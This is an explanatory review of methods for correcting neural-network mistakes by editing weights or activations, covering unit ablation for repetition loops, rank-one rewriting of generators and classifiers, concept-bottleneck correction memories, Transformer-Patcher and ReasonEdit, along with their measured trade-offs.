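Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automated the choice of which components to edit in a classifier built on CLIP that sorts waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the classifier often mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird. The researchers split CLIP's activations into components with a network similar to a sparse autoencoder but spanning several layers. They made one list of the components that mattered for training images with water backgrounds and another for land backgrounds. Components on both lists presumably responded to the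 birds themselves, so the researchers left them alone. They set each component on only one list to its average activation instead of zero.

Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. SpLiCE, an earlier method in which people removed concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" by hand, reached 60% and 97%.

Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active components gave 22% accuracy for waterbirds and 100% for landbirds, which means the classifier answered "landbird" more often. The selected edit may partly make it answer "waterbird" more often. If so, the classifier would get more landbirds on water wrong, but the paper gives results only for birds on land.

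### Repetition loops in language models

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied similar edits to Google's Gemma 4 language models, which sometimes start repeating themselves while writing long lists. The smallest model, E2B, once listed 47 constellations mostly correctly and then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88.

The researchers used measurements rather than human feedback to choose which units to edit. They ranked units with a gradient-based attribution score, tried edits to the top candidates, and counted loops in complete outputs with an automatic detector. They ablated a unit by setting its outgoing weights to zero.

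On the prompts used to choose the edits, E2B looped in 13 of 128 outputs. Zeroing three units cut this to 4. The remaining loops settled on various constellation names, which suggests that other units could sustain the same fault. Reversing the sign of one unit's outgoing weights, so that it counteracted the loop, eliminated all 13 but lowered one benchmark score by about 2.6 percentage points. A two-unit edit reversed the same unit a little less strongly and tripled another unit's outgoing weights. It also eliminated all 13 loops, and its largest drop on any benchmark was 0.74 points.

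The researchers then fixed their edits and tested them with new prompts and new random seeds:

| Model | Edit | Loops on prompts used to choose the edit (of 128) | Loops on new prompts (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One unit reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | One unit reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three units zeroed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three "experts" (blocks of units) zeroed | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
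| 31B | 1,062 units zeroed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

On the new prompts, the one-unit edit removed five loops and introduced three, although it had looked perfect on the original prompts. Across the four models, with the two-unit edit used for E2B, the number of loops in 384 outputs fell from 46 to 12.

The best evidence for ablation is the result for E4B, where the edit zeroed three of 430,080 units. The researchers compared each model's chosen edit with five random edits of the same size and type. E4B's chosen edit beat all five, both with and without the model's optional reasoning step. The 26B model's chosen edit did no better than some of the random ones.

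Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops before, and all the loops occurred on those four. The other two asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on them before or after editing. The test therefore shows that the edits can still work when a prompt is reworded, but it provides little evidence about whether they work on new kinds of list.

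An output without a loop can still be a poor answer. With the two-unit edit, E2B's average coverage of the required items fell from 79.5% to 69.5% on new prompts with a fixed set of correct answers. The model also ended 81 of 96 outputs naturally, down from 90. E4B's coverage hardly changed.

Lazaridis and colleagues also compared their edits with a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. On E4B, this training left the number of loops at 18, while zeroing three units cut it to 2. Training worked better than editing on Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another developer. One detector found repetition in 181 of 400 outputs from the original model, 104 after an edit that reversed 100 units, and none after training that stopped early. However, 54 of the 111 outputs that stopped repeating after the edit still ran until they reached the length limit, as did 113 of the 181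 that stopped repeating after training.

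## How can one corrected example be written into the weights as a general rule?

Zeroing a unit removes everything it contributes and can't put anything in its place. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to replace one behaviour of an image generator with another. A user corrects a single generated picture, and software calculates a small change to one layer's weights so that the generator makes the same correction in new pictures.

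### Copy, paste and context

The user works with generated pictures in an interface and doesn't have to look at any units. The user copies something from one picture, such as a rider's helmet, and pastes it onto a horse's head in another to show what the generator should have drawn there. The user then marks the context, a few similar places where the same change should happen, such as the heads of four other horses. Applying the change takes about eight seconds on one graphics processor.

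After this edit, the generator drew hats on horses of different kinds and in different poses, although its training pictures included no horses with hats. The context step matters because, from one pasted picture, the rule could apply to just that horse, to all horses' heads or to other animals' heads too. In this step the person helps decide which inputs count as similar, whereas ablating a unit has an effect wherever that unit would have been active.

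### A layer as a memory

To turn the pasted picture into a weight edit, Bau and colleagues treat one layer as a memory. At each position in a picture, the layer receives a list of activations from the layer before it, called the key, k. It multiplies the key by its weight matrix, W, to produce another list, called the value, v:

v = Wk

Later layers turn the value into visible shapes. In a typical layer, each key has 512 numbers, and each value has 2,304 numbers that describe a small patch of the picture. Similar places in different pictures tend to have similar keys, so changing the value for one key should also change the values for similar keys.

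The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates from the 1970s. If all the keys are perpendicular to one another, a matrix can store a value for each without interference. But if each key has 512 numbers, at most 512 keys can be perpendicular to one another, and a generator draws far more kinds of detail than that. Some keys have to overlap, so changing the value for one also changes the output for others.

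The aim is to find a new matrix, W′, that gives the corrected value v for the key k while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be keys from ordinary pictures, and let D = W′ − W be the change in the weights. The total disturbance is:

‖Dk₁‖² + ‖Dk₂‖² + …

The correction also requires Dk to equal v − Wk, the gap between the output the user wants and the layer's current output.

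Each row of D can be worked out separately. Write one row as a column of numbers, d. Its share of the disturbance is dᵀCd, where C summarises the ordinary keys:

C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

The symbol ᵀ turns a column into a row, so aᵀb multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results, while abᵀ is a table of every number in a multiplied by every number in b. Each entry of C therefore measures how strongly two of the layer's inputs tend to be active together.

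The row must satisfy dᵀk = r, where r is the matching number in v − Wk. Under that constraint, the disturbance is smallest when Cd is a multiple of k. So d = λC⁻¹k, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C and λ is a single number. Substituting this into the constraint gives λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), and putting the rows back together gives the whole update:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k, so the change is called a rank-one update. The value v affects only the multiple used for each row. C doesn't depend on the correction, so the software can calculate it once and reuse it for every edit.

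Multiplying both sides by some other key, q, shows what the edit does there:

W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k

This weight edit is equivalent to steering the layer's output with the vector v − Wk, at a strength s that depends on how well each new key matches the corrected one.

### How a correction spreads and interferes

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so the layer copies its input. The user wants the key k = (1, 1) to give v = (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). The gap v − Wk is (0, 2) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2, so the update adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) to W. The new matrix W′ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2).

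The table shows the effect on three other keys. The last column repeats the calculation for a layer whose first input is usually twice as strong as its second, which makes C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]].

| Key | Original output | Edited output | s | Edited output with the other C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), corrected | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0.4) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 0.5 | (0, 2.6) |
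| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, −2.2) |

With the identity matrix as C, the perpendicular key (1, −1) keeps its output, while the nearby key (1, 0) gets half of the correction, though nobody asked for a change there. This half-fixes the fault if (1, 0) comes from another picture with the same problem, but introduces an error if it comes from something the generator was drawing correctly. Generality and interference therefore come from the same overlap between keys.

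Changing C changes which keys keep their outputs. If the first input is usually stronger, the update mostly changes the weights on the second input, because changes there disturb ordinary outputs less. The key (1, 0) then gets only a fifth of the correction. The key (4, −1) now keeps its output instead of (1, −1), whose output moves in the opposite direction to the correction. Infinitely many matrices send (1, 1) to (1, 3), and the formula picks the one that least disturbs the layer's usual outputs, which may not be the one the user intended.

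### From the formula to a working generator

Bau and colleagues take only the direction of the update, C⁻¹k, from this formula when they edit their generators, because a real layer also includes nonlinear steps. They search for the rest by gradient descent, comparing the layer's final output with the pasted target after each step. Unlike the formula, this search may not reach the target exactly.

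Their main version lets all the layer's weights change during the search and regularly removes any part of the change that falls outside the permitted directions. An edit to the church generator took 2,001 steps, with this removal every ten steps. The pasted object can cover many positions, each with its own key, and the context adds more keys, so the software condenses the context keys into a small number of directions. It used one direction to turn domes into trees and ten to turn them into spires.

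The researchers tested two of these edits on 10,000 generated images each and used automatic classifiers to measure success. Unwanted change is the visual difference outside the mouth or dome, where 0 means no difference.

| Method | Smiling faces | Unwanted change | Dome pixels turned into spires | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.4% | – | – | – |
| Rewriting | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 |
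| Rewriting, context from one image | 82.1% | 0.05 | 90.1% | 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 |

Rewriting produced fewer smiles than fine-tuning but changed the rest of the face much less. Online workers who compared the two for realism preferred the fine-tuned face only 8.7% of the time. Removing the limit on direction produced the most smiles of the methods in the table, but over seven times as much unwanted change as rewriting. Marking several context images instead of one helped a little in both tests.

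The watermark experiment is closer to correcting a fault. A StyleGAN2 church generator had learned to add text resembling stock-photo watermarks, in the middle or at the bottom of the picture. The researchers marked the text in ten images and found the units most closely associated with it. They then compared two ways of removing it, counting visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

| Edit | Middle watermarks | Bottom watermarks |
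|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units zeroed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units zeroed | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one rewriting | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing 60 units also began to alter the churches. The target for the permanent weight edit was a single image from which an activation edit, zeroing 30 units, had removed the watermark. The weight edit worked better than zeroing those same units everywhere, probably because it depends on the whole key, whereas zeroing a unit removes it even where it helps generate part of a church. Finding no watermarks in 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

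The evidence for other edits is weaker. For the edit that removes glasses from faces, the paper shows the 12 images out of 1,000 that best matched the marked context. Most of the glasses disappeared, but some side arms and the distortion from the lenses remained. Similarly, the lamp's reflection stayed on the wall after someone dimmed the lamp.

A rewritten rule can also link distant parts of a scene. In a kitchen generator, adding windows normally made tabletops shinier. The researchers took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in their windows, marked the reflections and searched for a rank-one change that swapped bright reflections with dim ones. In the edited model, adding windows made the reflections weaker.

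### Snow as road

Santurkar and colleagues adapted rewriting to image classifiers, which don't output an image to paste into. Their exemplar is a pair of images identical except for one concept. For example, a person marks the road in a photograph of a police van and replaces it with a snow texture. The key is the layer's input for the snowy version, and the value is its output for the original. The edit therefore makes the classifier process snow as it would process road, without using the label "police van".

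The test used real photographs of seven other classes on snowy roads, including fire engines, school buses and motor scooters. There were about 20 photographs for most classes and nine for traffic lights. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. This is good evidence that the edit generalises, since both the vehicles and the snow were new to it, though the test set was small.

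Treating snow as road could reduce accuracy on classes for which snow is a useful clue, such as skis, so the researchers checked 246 ordinary test images containing snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. It could still have fallen further in a class with only a few images. The researchers also warn against making such an edit where snow is essential for recognising an object.

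To correct CLIP's typographic fault, they mapped the word "iPod" to a blank area. One edit used a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten note, paired with a copy in which a white patch covered the text. Another used a picture of a can opener with typed text on it. Each edit corrected every error on test photographs of six household objects with "iPod" notes attached, without substantially lowering accuracy on normal iPod pictures. Fine-tuning all the later layers did substantially lower that accuracy.

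The can-opener version is the stronger test because a teapot was also one of the six test objects. Its success shows that the correction carries over to new objects and from typed to handwritten text. But every note had the same word on it, so the result doesn't show whether the edit would help with other words, such as "pizza" on an apple.

### Testing across classes

To test more than two edits, Santurkar and colleagues generated their own faults. They used one network to find a concept, such as road or grass, in existing photographs, and another to give it a new texture, such as snow, wood or graffiti. They kept concepts that, when altered, caused many errors in at least three classes. They excluded cases where the concept was the object being classified, because a classifier can't be expected to identify a dog's breed after the dog's texture has changed.

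All the exemplars for an edit came from one class, such as cars with wooden wheels. The test images included other classes with the same change, such as scooters with wooden wheels, and some used wood textures that the exemplars hadn't shown. The measure was:

errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

The score counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the texture changed. If the new texture causes 50 errors and an edit reduces them to 35, the score is 30%. If the edit instead increases them to 60, the score is −20%.

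With three exemplars, editing often reduced errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed, and adding exemplars often made the problem worse. Both methods did fairly well on new images from the class that supplied the exemplars, so a test limited to that class would have missed the main difference between them.

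The labels probably explain much of this. Fine-tuning on snowy police vans rewards any change that raises the score for "police van", including counting snow as evidence for it, just as fine-tuning the small classifier at the start made text count as evidence for apples. The rewriting edit can't learn that shortcut directly because its target is the layer's output for a normal road.

These results required more data than the three exemplars. For each test, the researchers used 30% of the other altered images, including images from other classes, to choose the layer and training settings, then scored the edit on the rest. Someone correcting a newly noticed mistake wouldn't usually have those images. The snow and iPod edits are more realistic in this respect because they used settings that had worked well in the synthetic tests.

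When the update was not limited to one direction, the edit corrected far fewer errors in every class, which suggests that it was overfitting the exemplars. Editing later layers worked better than editing earlier ones. Requiring the altered and original images to match everywhere, instead of only where the concept appeared, also helped. The researchers suspect that the unchanged parts of the image help preserve what the layer already does.

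### What the edit costs elsewhere

An edit may make a classifier less robust even if its accuracy on ordinary images barely changes. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, tested edited classifiers on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, and on collections that included paintings and drawings. They measured the loss of robustness on both the original task and the edited one. For a snow edit, the first test would use blurry images from all classes, and the second would use blurry images of vehicles on snow.

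Every editing method tested made the models less robust. Methods that changed fewer weights tended to lose less robustness on the original task, and rewriting lost less than fine-tuning the whole model. For some layers, however, fine-tuning that layer alone reduced robustness more than fine-tuning the whole model.

Brown and colleagues also asked how much of rewriting's success depends on treating the layer as a memory. Their simpler method adds a low-rank change to the layer's weights and learns all of it by gradient descent, without calculating C or C⁻¹k. It performed competitively with rewriting, and they conclude that much of rewriting's benefit comes from the limit on rank alone. However, its accuracy fell more than rewriting's when they corrupted the test images for the edited task.

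Their comparison may understate how well rewriting works, because their code subtracted the average key before calculating C, which the original method did not do. Their exemplars also came from every class in the test, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had used exemplars from only one, so the result doesn't show that the simpler method would carry a correction from police vans to school buses.

One way to reduce the damage is to apply only part of an edit by mixing the original weights with the edited ones:

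W(α) = (1 − α)W + αW′

In the two-input example, setting α = 0.5 halves both the correction and the interference. The output for (1, 1) moves to (1, 2), halfway to the target, and the output for (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1). The trade-off can be better in real networks. Brown and colleagues found that as α increased, accuracy rose on the new task and fell on ordinary images, but some intermediate values kept much of the gain with a smaller loss on ordinary images.

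### Choosing weights in vision transformers

Rewriting a classifier requires a person to name the concept, mark it in the image and supply a substitute. People often know only that the label is wrong. Yang and colleagues' method for vision transformers needs only the misclassified image and its correct label. It fine-tunes the model on that image, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, selects which weights may change.

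The hypernetwork learns from artificial mistakes:

1. Software pastes a patch from one photograph onto another, which usually shifts the classifier's prediction.
2. The hypernetwork proposes a mask that marks some weights as editable.
3. Five steps of fine-tuning adjust those weights to restore the original prediction.
4. Training rewards masks that restore the prediction while marking few weights.

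No person labels these examples. The method is also limited to the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10, which gave the best balance in an earlier test on volleyballs that the model had misclassified as basketballs.

To build a benchmark, the researchers searched for photographs on which a stronger classifier disagreed with the one they wanted to edit, and two of the researchers checked the labels. This produced 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each covering one kind of confusion, such as cheeseburgers labelled as plates. They added two groups of AI-generated images, one in the style of oil paintings and one with stage lighting.

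Generality was tested by correcting one image at a time and running the edited model on every other image in the group. The 123 volleyball pictures give 123 × 122 = 15,006 such tests. Locality was tested on 2,071 images close to the boundary between two labels, where even a small edit could change the predicted label.

Most methods corrected the chosen image nearly every time, but few combined generality with locality. The learned masks gave the best trade-off on the benchmark. Allowing fewer weights to change improved locality but reduced generality, and combining the masks from two or three mistakes improved the results. A random mask of the same size did about as well as standard ways of limiting fine-tuning, but it did much worse than the learned mask when it covered less than 1.65% of the model's weights. Much of the benefit of larger masks may therefore come simply from limiting how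 many weights change, as Brown and colleagues found for low-rank updates.

The photograph groups are a weaker test of generality than Santurkar and colleagues' test across classes. Every picture in the volleyball group has the same right answer, so an edit that makes the model answer "volleyball" more often would score well. Only the locality test could detect this, and it may contain few pictures of basketballs. The two AI-generated groups are a harder test because they cover 22 and 32 classes.

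Yang and colleagues also tried ROME, which uses the memory idea to change facts in language models, but it generalised poorly in vision transformers.

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, argue that earlier methods edit the wrong part of the model. They found that attention heads influence a vision transformer's predictions more than its feed-forward parts do. Their method identifies the heads most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features. It also learns a projection matrix that adjusts the image representation to keep predictions on unrelated images stable. They report that their corrections generalise better and affect unrelated predictions less than those made by existing methods for vision transformers.

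This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning the attention parts of a vision transformer reduced locality, which led them to edit the feed-forward parts. But Huang and colleagues remove selected features rather than retrain whole attention blocks, and they add a separate step to protect other predictions, so the best place to edit may depend on the kind of edit.

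### A stronger fine-tuning baseline

Many claims for editing rest on comparisons with fine-tuning, so they depend on how well researchers did the fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* found a basic problem in studies of language models: they usually trained the model on one corrected fact until the model learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly.

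With 1,000 factual corrections to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, switching one fine-tuning method to repeated passes raised reliability from 75.3% to 99.7%. Generality, measured on reworded questions, rose from 67.2% to 91.8%. Under the old procedure, later corrections had overwritten earlier ones, so the final model got only 51% of the first fifth of the corrections right, compared with 96% of the last fifth. Updating on several facts at a time, instead of one, also did less harm to the model's other abilities.

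The paper then combined these changes with a careful choice of which weights to train. The table compares the resulting method with two methods based on the memory approach, after 3,000 corrections to the same Llama model. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that should not affect facts the model needs to keep. General ability is average performance on five standard benchmarks.

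| Method | Reliability | Generality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Improved fine-tuning | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

MEMIT did better than fine-tuning on another set of facts, where the generality test put irrelevant text before the question. MEMIT scored 48.5% and fine-tuning 33.2%. Fine-tuning overtook it after the researchers added similar text to the training examples, as MEMIT already did. After the improved method made 100,000 corrections to a 72-billion-parameter model, reliability was 99.8% and generality was 57.6%, while general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

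These experiments covered only language models, and the flaw they revealed doesn't explain the classifier results. The snow and iPod edits each used one exemplar, so there was no later correction to overwrite it. Santurkar and colleagues had also tried several layers and learning rates for fine-tuning in their synthetic tests. Their baseline was instead handicapped because all its labelled examples came from one class. Fine-tuning on snowy pictures of several kinds of vehicle would be a fairer comparison, because the model could no longer reduce its errors just by linking snow to police vans. A person would have to prepare a few more exemplars for this.

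## How can a stored correction find the later inputs it should apply to?

The weight edits described so far apply to new inputs automatically, and the more closely an input's activations match the corrected ones, the more of the correction it gets. Another approach leaves the existing weights unchanged, stores each correction and adds a rule for when to use it. The rule has to define what makes two inputs similar and how similar they must be for the correction to apply.

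### Correcting one input at a time

People can correct a concept bottleneck model without knowing anything about units. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and models that identify 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The first part of each model, g, scores the concepts, and the second part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone. As in the strainer example, a person corrects a concept by overwriting its score, and f recalculates the label.

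In the tests, software made the corrections instead of a person, using the recorded values. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Supplying the true value of a concept doesn't always help. Corrections helped most in models whose f was trained on true concept values, though these models were slightly less accurate without corrections. In an X-ray model whose training put too little weight on the concepts, replacing the predicted values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The number labelled "bone spurs" may also have encoded other information that f relied on.

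In Koh and colleagues' work, each correction applied to only one image. They ended their paper by asking how models could learn from corrections to avoid similar mistakes.

### A memory of past corrections

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, proposed an answer, the concept bottleneck memory model. It adds two linked memories to a concept bottleneck model, which otherwise stays the same:

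1. When a person corrects an image's concepts, the mistake memory stores the image's encoding. This is the list of activations that enters the last layer of g.
2. The intervention memory stores the corrected concept values, linked to that encoding.
3. For each new image, the software measures the distance between its encoding and every stored one.
4. If the nearest stored mistake is within a set threshold, the software overwrites the new image's concepts with the stored values, and f recalculates the label. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

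This can only repair errors in the concepts. If the concepts are right and the label is still wrong, the fault lies in f.

Suppose a model reads a handwritten digit and then answers "odd" or "even", and each image's encoding has two numbers. The model has misread a 9 with encoding (3, 4) as a 4, and a 2 with encoding (0, 0) as a 7. A person has corrected both mistakes. A new image has the encoding (4, 5), which is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, from the first mistake and √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4, from the second. With a threshold of 2, the model reuses the first correction and treats the new image as a 9. The table adds three more images and two other thresholds.

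| New image | Encoding | Distance to nearest mistake | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, misread as 4 | (4, 5) | 1.4 | 4, even | 9, odd | 9, odd |
| 9, misread as 4 | (5, 6) | 2.8 | 4, even | 4, even | 9, odd |
| 4, read correctly | (2, 3) | 1.4 | 4, even | 9, odd | 9, odd |
| 7, misread as 4 | (4, 3) | 1.4 | 4, even | 9, odd | 9, odd |

A threshold of 3 gives the most correct labels, three out of four, but it mislabels the one image that the model had read correctly. The 7 gets the right label only because 9 is odd too. No threshold can separate the first image from the third, because they are equally far from the stored mistake.

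Steinmann and colleagues look for the largest threshold that does not lower accuracy on the training images. This rule still allows new errors, because accuracy can stay the same when the memory corrects some predictions and makes others wrong.

### What the memory saved and what it missed

The researchers tested the memory on birds and digits, again using recorded values in place of a person's corrections. For birds, they stored corrections for a set of photographs, then tested the memory on copies of those photographs with changes such as blur, noise or different colours. The digit models classified digits as odd or even. One had very few 9s in its training data, another was trained on digits with misleading colours, and a third was trained on handwritten digits but tested on house numbers. The table compares the memory with fine-tuning on the images that supplied the corrections.

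| Test | Original accuracy | Fine-tuned | With memory | Corrections reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 289 |
| Digits, few 9s in training | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 416 |
| Digits, misleading colours | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% | 913 |
| House numbers | 51.0% | – | 57.3% | 7,809 |

Each time the memory reuses a correction, nobody has to make one by hand. In the colour test, the stored corrections came from a tenth of the 10,000 test images. The model got about 31% of its images wrong, so the memory probably held around 300 corrections and reused each about three times. The bird memory reused its corrections much less often. It must have held more than 1,000, since the model misclassified about 23% of nearly 6,000 unaltered photographs, but it reused them only 289 times on average for each kind of alteration.

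The memory applied no correction to 64% of the model's mistakes in the test with few 9s, 73% in the colour test and 87% in the bird test. It also applied corrections to between 0.8% and 3.2% of the images the model had classified correctly.

A match can also supply the wrong correction. In the digit tests, each stored correction sets one of ten concepts to 1 and the rest to 0, so a correction for the wrong digit gets exactly two concepts wrong. After correction, 95.5% of the concept values were right in the colour test, so about 22% of reused corrections gave the wrong digit. For house numbers, 87.3% of the values were right, so about 64% gave the wrong digit. The model still answered "odd" or "even" correctly for 60.8% of those house numbers, but guessing would get 50%. The improvement on house numbers is therefore weak evidence that the memory was matching inputs with the same mistake.

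Fine-tuning did better than the memory in two of the three tests that included it, but only after several passes through the data. After a single pass, it did worse in all three. A memory is also easier to inspect, and a user can delete a bad correction from it, whereas undoing one correction in a fine-tuned model is hard.

The same memory can flag new images for a person to correct, instead of applying a correction automatically. It flags the images that lie close to past mistakes. On bird photographs, correcting the flagged images gave 75.5% of the largest possible gain in accuracy, compared with 70.1% when the software flagged the images on which the model was least confident. On ordinary handwritten digits, where the few mistakes had little in common, flagging by memory gave only 5.9% of the possible gain, while flagging by low confidence gave 57.6%.

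### Making an ordinary classifier accept concept corrections

Most classifiers have no concept layer to correct. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, translate a person's correction into an edit to an ordinary network's activations. They first train a probe, q, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer. This needs concept labels for only a small set of images. When a person supplies corrected concept values, c′, the software looks for new activations, z′, that minimise:

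λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the person's values, and d is the distance between the old activations z and the new activations z′. A larger λ puts more weight on matching the person's values than a smaller one does, and less on staying close to z. The later layers then compute a new answer from z′. With a linear probe for a single concept, the solution moves z along the probe's direction, so the method is a form of steering whose strength the software calculates for each input.

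Koh and colleagues had doubted that this kind of correction would be straightforward. They argued that a probe may predict a concept accurately without showing how to change the activations for that concept alone, and that the later layers may make little use of the information the probe detects. Laguna and colleagues ran into this problem with chest X-rays. The label was whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 other items from the radiologists' reports, so the true concept values should have largely determined the label. But correcting the concepts in this way did not improve the original network's predictions.

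Their remedy is to fine-tune the network so that it responds to corrections. They define intervenability as the average fall in the prediction error when someone supplies corrected concepts:

intervenability = average of (loss before correction − loss after correction)

The fine-tuning minimises the loss after correction. It changes only the layers after z, so the activations at z stay the same and the probe remains valid. On the chest X-rays, the fine-tuned network responded to corrections better than a concept bottleneck model did. Even without corrections, its chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one rose slightly, from 78.9% to 80.8%, compared with 76.5% for the concept bottleneck model.

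These corrections also last for only one input. But the memory described above needs only an encoding and a way to apply a correction, so it could in principle store them too.

### Shuffled concepts as a control

A correction might raise accuracy just because it strengthens some activations, whatever the concepts mean. Shi, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using a version of CLIP that compares images and text through named concepts. An object detector listed the concepts present in each image. The researchers added a fixed amount to the activation of each listed concept and reran the classifier.

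The edit raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1%, correcting 41.1% of the errors and breaking 2.7% of the correct predictions. On bird photographs, it raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%, correcting 60.7% of the errors and breaking 9.9% of the correct predictions. The researchers then shuffled the link between the listed concepts and the activations, so that the edit strengthened the same number of activations but the wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the bird photographs, so the gain depended on which concepts the edit strengthened.

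The shuffled control can't show that the gain came from correcting what the model recognised in the picture, because shuffling destroys both the information about the picture and a hint about its class. The researchers gave the detector only concepts associated with each image's true class, so the list of concepts strongly hinted at the answer. In a separate check on ImageNet, they deleted every concept that the detector had not been asked about. This ignored what the detector had found in the picture, but it still raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, almost as much as the main edit. A better control would ask the detector about the concepts of several plausible classes, without revealing which was right.

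On ImageNet, adding four times as much to each listed concept corrected more errors (52.8%) but made 17.3% of the correct predictions wrong, and accuracy fell to 77.3%. No person supplied concepts in these tests, and each image got its own list, so the results don't show whether one correction can help with later images.

### One new unit for each mistake

In the methods above, a correction is a set of concept values. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, instead store each correction as a new unit in a language model's last feed-forward layer. If q is the list of activations entering that layer, the new unit's activation and the layer's new output are:

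a = max(0, q·k + b)

new output = old output + a·v

The key k and the number b determine which inputs activate the unit, and v determines what it does to the output. The original weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the new unit so that the model gives the right answer and the unit is active on the input the model got wrong but inactive on a sample of other inputs. The researchers kept activations from 40,000 examples for this sample. When a model gets several words of an answer wrong, it needs a new unit for each wrong word.

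This trigger covers a different region from the memory's threshold. In the digit example, with k = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −4, the unit's activation is 1 for the stored mistake at (3, 4), 3.8 for the misread 9 at (5, 6), and 0 for the correctly read 4 at (2, 3). No distance threshold around the stored mistake could include the 9 and exclude the 4. But the unit's activation is also 1.4 for an input at (9, 0), which is 7.2 away from the stored mistake. The unit is active for everything on one side of a line, however far away, which is why training it on unrelated examples matters.

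The researchers tested a small fact-checking model and a small question-answering model, correcting errors as they arose with the right answers from the datasets. They then reworded the questions and statements that had led to corrections. The patched models answered 82% of the reworded versions correctly in both tasks. Models that had all their weights fine-tuned after each mistake answered 74% correctly in fact-checking and 68% in question answering, and lost many of the earlier corrections.

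A longer test comes closer to measuring whether corrections prevent later mistakes. The original question-answering model made 2,766 errors on a stream of 5,317 questions. When the researchers added units after each error, the model needed only 2,308 corrections, so earlier corrections prevented about a sixth of the errors. Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing other outputs needed 2,821 corrections, slightly more than the original number of errors. The model with the added units kept only 94.8% of its original accuracy on a separate test set.

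### Retrieving a written explanation

ReasonEdit, the method from Qiu and colleagues mentioned earlier, stores people's reasons as well as the right answer. It works with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A correction consists of the image, the question, the right answer and several factual statements that explain the answer. The software pairs each statement with the part of the image that supports it, which is either marked by the user or found by the model. It then encodes each pair and stores the statement under that encoding. It also stores the right answer in an entry for the original image and question.

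For a new question, ReasonEdit finds the five nearest stored entries and adds their sentences to the prompt. If even the nearest entry is too far away, it adds nothing. ReasonEdit is not strictly an activation edit, since it affects activations only through the prompt.

The tests used explanations that people had already written for two public sets of image questions. On the larger set, the researchers stored corrections for 7,197 errors made by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used open model, and tested several kinds of new input. In the most demanding test, they identified facts the model had failed to recognise in the original image, found new images showing the same facts, and asked the original question again. The model answered 98% of these correctly, up from 37% before editing. GRACE, which stores corrections without using people's reasoning, reached 64%.

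The question and the right answer stayed the same in that test, so the model could have done well by repeating the stored answer without understanding the image. But the explanations also helped in a separate comparison, where the model scored 72% with only the stored answers, 82% with only the explanations and 98% with both.

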